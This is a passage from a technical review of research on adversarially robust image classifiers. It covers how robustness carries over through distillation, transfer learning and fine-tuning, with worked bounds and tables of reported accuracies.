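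Very small students didn't benefit. When the student had 0.21% of the teacher's parameters, its accuracy under attack was 1.15%, compared with 38.85% for the same network after adversarial training. Robustness could also transfer between datasets. A student that learned CIFAR-100 from a teacher adversarially trained on ImageNet was 65.7% accurate on clean images and 24.1% accurate under a 20-step attack. An adversarially trained network reached 60.4% and 23.5%, while an ordinary one reached 78.7% and 0%. This is closer to the transfer that Srinivas and Fleuret had in mind, but it is not a reason to prefer a robust teacher when the goal is clean accuracy.

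A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student either. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) shows this for an 18-layer student on CIFAR-10. Earlier work attributed the effect to saturation, meaning that students stop benefiting once the teacher is large or robust enough. The 2025 paper finds instead that a key factor is whether perturbations made to fool the student also fool the teacher. This depends on both networks, so measuring only the teacher, including its Lipschitz constant, can't determine how well it will pass on its robustness.

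### A bound for several teachers

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, prove a bound that does contain a Lipschitz constant, but it is the student's. Suppose a student imitates the weighted average of several teachers' scores. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the weighted average of the teachers' margins on an image, $\Delta$ the largest difference between any of the student's scores and the averaged score, and $L$ the student's Euclidean Lipschitz constant. After any perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the student's margin is at least

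$$\bar\gamma - 2\Delta - 2L\epsilon .$$

The first two terms bound the student's margin on the clean image. Averaging the scores of several teachers gives a margin at least as large as their average margin, and possibly larger if they confuse the image with different classes. Imperfect imitation can lower the correct score by $\Delta$ and raise another by $\Delta$. The perturbation can then move each of these scores by a further $L\epsilon$.

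Take two teachers with equal weights and margins of 4 and 2, so that $\bar\gamma = 3$. If $\Delta = 0.5$, $L = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the student's margin is at least $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, and the prediction can't change. The guarantee holds for all perturbations shorter than

$$\frac{\bar\gamma - 2\Delta}{2L} = \frac{3-1}{10} = 0.2 .$$

With $L = 20$ this distance shrinks to 0.05. Making the teachers smoother affects the bound only if it also changes their margins, the mismatch or the student's constant.

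Once the student is trained, the theorem's certificate is a weaker version of the ordinary margin certificate, because one can measure the student's margin directly instead of bounding it through the teachers. The factor 2 could also be $\sqrt2$, as in the earlier Euclidean certificate. With a student margin of 2 and $L = 5$, that certificate gives a radius of 0.28 instead of 0.2. The theorem's main use is to show that distillation should aim for teachers with large margins, close imitation and a smooth student.

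Li and colleagues applied the approach to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. Their student learned from one adversarially trained teacher and one ordinary teacher, with weights that depended on each teacher's confidence. They didn't measure the student's Lipschitz constant, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. Even their weakest attack can change every pixel value by 1/255, which can move an ImageNet input a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. In the example above, the student's constant would have to be below about 0.66 to guarantee that the prediction stays the same at that distance.

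The abstract reports a gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy for the main student, a vision transformer, but the detailed results show a much smaller one. Adding a second teacher to the robust one raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 49.00% to 49.34% and clean accuracy from 61.84% to 63.48%, but lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 13.76% to 12.92%. A 101-layer residual network gained more, rising from 20.44% to 27.30% under the weakest attack. The second teacher in these experiments was an ordinary CLIP model, so the improvements came from adding a teacher without adversarial training, not from making the robust teacher smoother.

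## Do smooth pretrained networks adapt better to new tasks?

Adversarially trained networks often adapt better to new tasks than ordinary ones, although they are less accurate on the task they were trained for. The advantage is large when the new images have low resolution, and small or absent otherwise. These networks tend to be smoother, but the experiments don't show that smoothness causes the advantage.

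The work in this section reuses the pretrained network itself instead of training a student to imitate it. One way is to train a new last layer and freeze the rest. The other is to fine-tune some or all of the weights. The first is a more direct test of what the network learned in pretraining, because fine-tuning can replace the pretrained features.

### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained four residual networks of different depths and widths on ImageNet, both normally and adversarially. The adversary could change each image by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, for values of $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 5. A change of length 3, spread evenly over an image, moves each pixel value by about 2 out of 255. They then adapted the networks to 12 other classification tasks.

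With frozen features, the best robust network beat the best ordinary one on all 12 tasks. It led by 21.1 points on CIFAR-100, 14.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 to 6.8 on seven other tasks. On textures, flowers and pets it led by at most 0.22 points. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the lead to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and at most 1.4 elsewhere, and the ordinary network was slightly ahead on two tasks.

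The best $\epsilon$ varied between tasks, so Salman and colleagues searched for it separately on each. They chose $\epsilon$, the architecture and the training settings using one set of random seeds, then averaged the accuracy over ten runs with different seeds. This prevents a lucky run from inflating the result. However, the paper lists only training and test images for each task, so they may have used the test images to make these choices. They also tried several values of $\epsilon$ for the robust networks, while the ordinary ones had no such setting to tune.

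The choice matters a great deal. For a 50-layer network with frozen features, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | Ordinary | $\epsilon=0.25$ | $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon=3$ | $\epsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 75.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
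| Food | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 |

At $\epsilon=3$, the robust network is 21 points better than the ordinary one on CIFAR-100 but 8 points worse on pets. Salman and colleagues found the same pattern in six other architectures when they fixed $\epsilon$ at 3 and fine-tuned all the weights. Every robust network did better than its ordinary counterpart on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the robust networks did worse in 29 of 30 comparisons on five other tasks.

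Among these robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues therefore suggest that robustness and accuracy each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy. This would explain why a moderate $\epsilon$ is often best for transfer.

The widest network's gains from adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.01$ are hard to attribute to robustness. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on food. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a level. The same $\epsilon$ had little effect on the other three architectures, so the ordinarily trained version of the widest network may have differed from the adversarially trained one in some other way.

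Several of the reported gains depend on this network. Without it, the best robust network leads by about 0.15 points on the food dataset, and the ordinary network leads by 0.75 points on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. The large gains on the CIFAR datasets remain. Salman and colleagues also report that robust networks keep improving with width while ordinary ones stop improving, but that comparison also includes this network.

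### Few examples and small images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, studied how the advantage of robust networks depends on the amount of target data. They trained one ordinary and three robust versions of a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They fine-tuned these networks 14,400 times in total, varying the target task, the number of target images and the number of layers retrained. The robust network trained on perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 3 did better than those trained with maximum-norm limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Retraining one to three blocks of convolutional layers worked better than retraining nine blocks or only the last layer.

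With three retrained blocks, the robust network beat the ordinary one on all six tasks and learned faster. Its lead was largest when there were few target images. It gained most on SVHN and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), the datasets least like ImageNet. Utrera and colleagues picked the robust network and the number of blocks by test accuracy, so these results may also be somewhat optimistic.

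In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, a network trained to be robust in the maximum norm transferred worse to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary one. The norm alone can't explain this, because Salman and colleagues also trained networks to be robust in this norm, and theirs transferred better than ordinary ones to both datasets.

Image resolution may explain why a large $\epsilon$ helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Salman and colleagues consider two classes that differ only in one pixel, which is 0 in one class and $\delta$ in the other. An ordinary network can tell them apart however small $\delta$ is, but a network trained to ignore changes of length $\epsilon$ may not be able to if $\delta$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. Tasks that depend on fine detail should therefore need a small $\epsilon$. CIFAR images have only 32 by 32 pixels and must be enlarged for an ImageNet network,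 so they contain little fine detail and their classes differ across many pixels.

To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The accuracies of the 50-layer networks with frozen features, in per cent, were:

| Task | Original images, ordinary | Original images, $\epsilon=3$ | Shrunk images, ordinary | Shrunk images, $\epsilon=3$ |
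|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0 | 87.4 | 56.6 | 78.9 |

The ranking reversed on all four tasks when only the detail in the images changed. Much of the large gain on CIFAR therefore seems to come from robust networks working better on blurred images. Adversarial training discourages reliance on fine detail, because small perturbations can alter it. The resulting features are less sensitive in particular directions, which a single Lipschitz constant doesn't identify.

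Utrera and colleagues favour a related explanation, that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but have altered textures. The robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly, against 11.4% for the ordinary one. After fine-tuning, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. But a preference for shape isn't enough by itself. Networks that Salman and colleagues pretrained on Stylized ImageNet transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every task they compared.

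### Restricting the features instead

A network can be easy to attack and still transfer well. Suppose all the images in both the pretraining task and the new task lie on a line in the plane, and a network's output depends on the position along the line plus 1,000 times the distance from it. A tiny step off the line changes the output greatly, so the network is easy to attack. But that distance is zero for every real image, so the steepness doesn't affect accuracy on either task. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an argument of this kind to show that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

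They propose a different condition, which restricts the feature extractors that pretraining can produce. Let $f$ be the pretrained feature extractor and $g$ a last layer. Write $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ for the expected loss on the source and target tasks, and $g_S$ for the last layer trained on the source task. Xu and colleagues define the relative transfer loss as

$$\tau = \min_g \ell_T(g\circ f) - \ell_S(g_S \circ f),$$

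which is the lowest target loss that a new last layer can reach, minus the source loss. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of feature extractors that training can choose from, then

$$\tau \;\le\; \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\min_g \ell_S(g\circ f) - \min_g \ell_T(g\circ f)\Big| .$$

The inequality holds because the source loss $\ell_S(g_S\circ f)$ is at least the lowest source loss that any last layer can reach with $f$, so $\tau$ is at most the difference between the two minima for the trained $f$. The right-hand side is the largest such difference over all of $\mathcal F$. If regularisation removes some extractors from $\mathcal F$, this largest difference cannot increase.

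Xu and colleagues prove that if the loss of every permitted network, as a function of the input and its label, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, then the right-hand side is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the tasks. This is the smallest average distance that the labelled examples of one task must move to match those of the other. The bound resembles the term $KH$ in Srinivas and Fleuret's inequality, but it uses an average distance instead of the largest one.

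The bound concerns relative loss, which can improve without any benefit on the new task. Suppose the correct output is always 1 on the source task and 0.5 on the target task, the loss is the absolute error, and the network can only output a constant of at most $c$ and is not retrained. With $c=1$ the network outputs 1, giving a source loss of 0 and a target loss of 0.5. With $c=0$ it outputs 0, giving a source loss of 1 and the same target loss of 0.5. The relative loss falls from 0.5 to $-0.5$, but the network does no better on the target task. With $c=0.5$ the target loss would be zero, so in this example moderate regularisation helps but strong regularisation undoes the benefit.

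Shrinking the features doesn't by itself improve the bound if a new last layer can undo the shrinking with larger weights. To improve the bound, either regularisation must rule out some feature extractors altogether or the last layer's weights must be limited.

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on 18-layer networks, which they transferred from CIFAR-10 to SVHN and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 by retraining only the last layer. Their main measure is target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for an ordinary network. If a penalty lowered source accuracy from 95% to 85% and target accuracy from 60% to 55%, this measure would improve by 5 points even though the network had become worse at both tasks.

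On this measure, robustness and transfer often moved in opposite directions. Forcing the last layer to have larger weights during pretraining improved relative transfer but reduced robustness, with a correlation of about $-0.9$. Xu and colleagues explain that large last-layer weights go with smaller features and a more sensitive network overall. The features can therefore become smoother even when the scores change more sharply with the input.

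Strengthening the Jacobian-norm penalty on the feature extractor also improved relative transfer, but it eventually reduced robustness because the network became less accurate on the source task. In some cases, simple regularisation gave higher absolute accuracy on the target task than ordinary or adversarial training, which is better evidence that it helps than a gain in relative transfer.

Training on altered images improved relative transfer only for some alterations. Adding more Gaussian noise improved it, while robustness rose at first and then fell. Blurring ImageNet images or reducing their resolution improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 but lowered robustness, which supports the explanation based on resolution. Rotating or shifting the images had no clear effect. The gains from adversarial training therefore can't be due merely to the network having seen altered images.

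### Average slope and clustered features

A feature extractor might also transfer well because it is flat on average, even if it is steep in a few places. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure this with geometric complexity, the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over the data:

$$\mathrm{GC}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2 .$$

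Geometric complexity is Bishop's noise penalty divided by $\sigma^2$, applied to the features instead of the network's output. It can be small even when the Lipschitz constant is large. Suppose a function with one output has a gradient of length 100 at one in a million images and length 1 at the rest. Its geometric complexity is about 1.01, but its Lipschitz constant is at least 100. However, if the Lipschitz constant is $L$, the geometric complexity is at most $L^2$ times the number of features.

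Munn and colleagues connect geometric complexity to transfer through neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average while the averages of different classes stay apart. For two classes, they measure this by

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average feature vector of class $i$ and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ the average squared distance from it. If both variances are 5 and the averages are 10 apart, $V$ is 0.05. A low value makes it easy to separate the classes from a few examples.

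If the features change little across the images of a class, they can't spread far. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise for suitable data by bounding the variance of any differentiable function by a constant $c$ times its geometric complexity. Munn and colleagues apply it to all $k$ source classes together. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the averages of classes $i$ and $j$, the average of $V$ over all pairs is at most

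$$\frac{c\,\mathrm{GC}(f)}{k-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}^2}.$$

Geometric complexity, like the Lipschitz constant, depends on the scale of the features. Rescaling the features multiplies $\mathrm{GC}(f)$ and every $d_{ij}^2$ by the same factor, so this bound stays the same.

The bound is too loose to guarantee tight clusters. The variance over all classes includes the distances between the class averages, so $c\,\mathrm{GC}(f)$ must be large whenever the classes are far apart. For ten classes, the bound is therefore at least 2.25, even if the sum counts each pair only once. If there are gaps between the classes, as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest, the Poincaré inequality also fails for every finite $c$, because a function that is constant on each class has no slope on the data but can still vary between classes. Applying the inequality within each class would avoid both problems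 if the classes have no gaps within them.

Transfer requires the target classes to form clusters too. Munn and colleagues' bound for new classes contains further terms, which can become arbitrarily large if two classes have similar average features. To control these terms, Munn and colleagues assume that every target class is a mixture of source classes. This holds if the source classes are dog breeds and the target class is "dog", but it may not hold when a network trained on photographs is applied to handwritten characters. They acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify in practice.

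Munn and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay while pretraining an 18-layer network on CIFAR-FS, a dataset for learning from few examples. They then tested it on new classes with five labelled images each. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more weight decay lowered the geometric complexity on the source classes and led to tighter clusters and higher accuracy on the new classes.

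These results fit the theory, but the same three settings also affect many other aspects of training. In related experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with lower geometric complexity also had higher test accuracy on their original task, so the better transfer could come from a generally better network. Munn and colleagues also penalised geometric complexity directly and found tighter clusters on the training task, which supports the link between the two. They note that neural collapse is implausible for language models, because there are usually far more possible next tokens than features.

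### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

Adapting a robust network to a new task can destroy its robustness even while its accuracy improves. In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained one network on CIFAR-100 and another on CIFAR-10, then adapted them to CIFAR-10 and SVHN using only unperturbed images. They froze the early layers and retrained a varying number of later blocks. Accuracy kept rising as they retrained more blocks. Accuracy under a 100-step attack rose at first, because the network improved at the new task, then fell until it was negligible.

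Their remedy limits how far a perturbation can move the features and how much the retrained layers can amplify that movement. During pretraining, they add a penalty on the distance between the features of each image and those of its perturbed copy. During fine-tuning, they aim to keep the Lipschitz constant of each retrained layer at or below 1, which they call non-expansive fine-tuning. If this succeeds and an attack moves the frozen features by at most $\eta$, the scores also move by at most $\eta$, so predictions with large enough margins don't change. This isn't guaranteed in practice, because they estimate $\eta$ during training from attacks that may miss the worst perturbation.

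Chen and colleagues report that the two measures together preserved up to about 28% more robustness than their baseline at the same accuracy. Freezing the learned scales and offsets in batch normalisation improved robustness further, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Their method needs no adversarial examples during fine-tuning, but whoever pretrains the network has to know which layers will later be frozen.

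Robustness also partly survived transfer in a more recent bachelor's thesis, *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026). Wünsch adapted robust networks from MNIST to EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters, and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Ordinary retraining kept about 66% of the robustness and was roughly 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch. Wünsch measured robustness by the smallest perturbation that an attack needed to change the prediction, so a stronger attack might give lower values.

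*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that fine-tuning vision transformers on corrupted images improved their accuracy on new images with the same kinds of corruption, but not on images with other kinds. These were common corruptions rather than worst-case perturbations, but the result suggests that training on altered images doesn't necessarily produce generally smoother features.

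*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) gives a theoretical result that is more favourable to robust pretraining. It studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. If the data for each class follow a Gaussian distribution, adversarial pretraining gives these networks the best possible robustness on tasks they haven't seen, which ordinary pretraining doesn't achieve even with unlimited data. The theorem concerns errors under attack, so it doesn't show whether the gains in ordinary accuracy that Salman and colleagues found in 2020 persist in today's large pretrained models.
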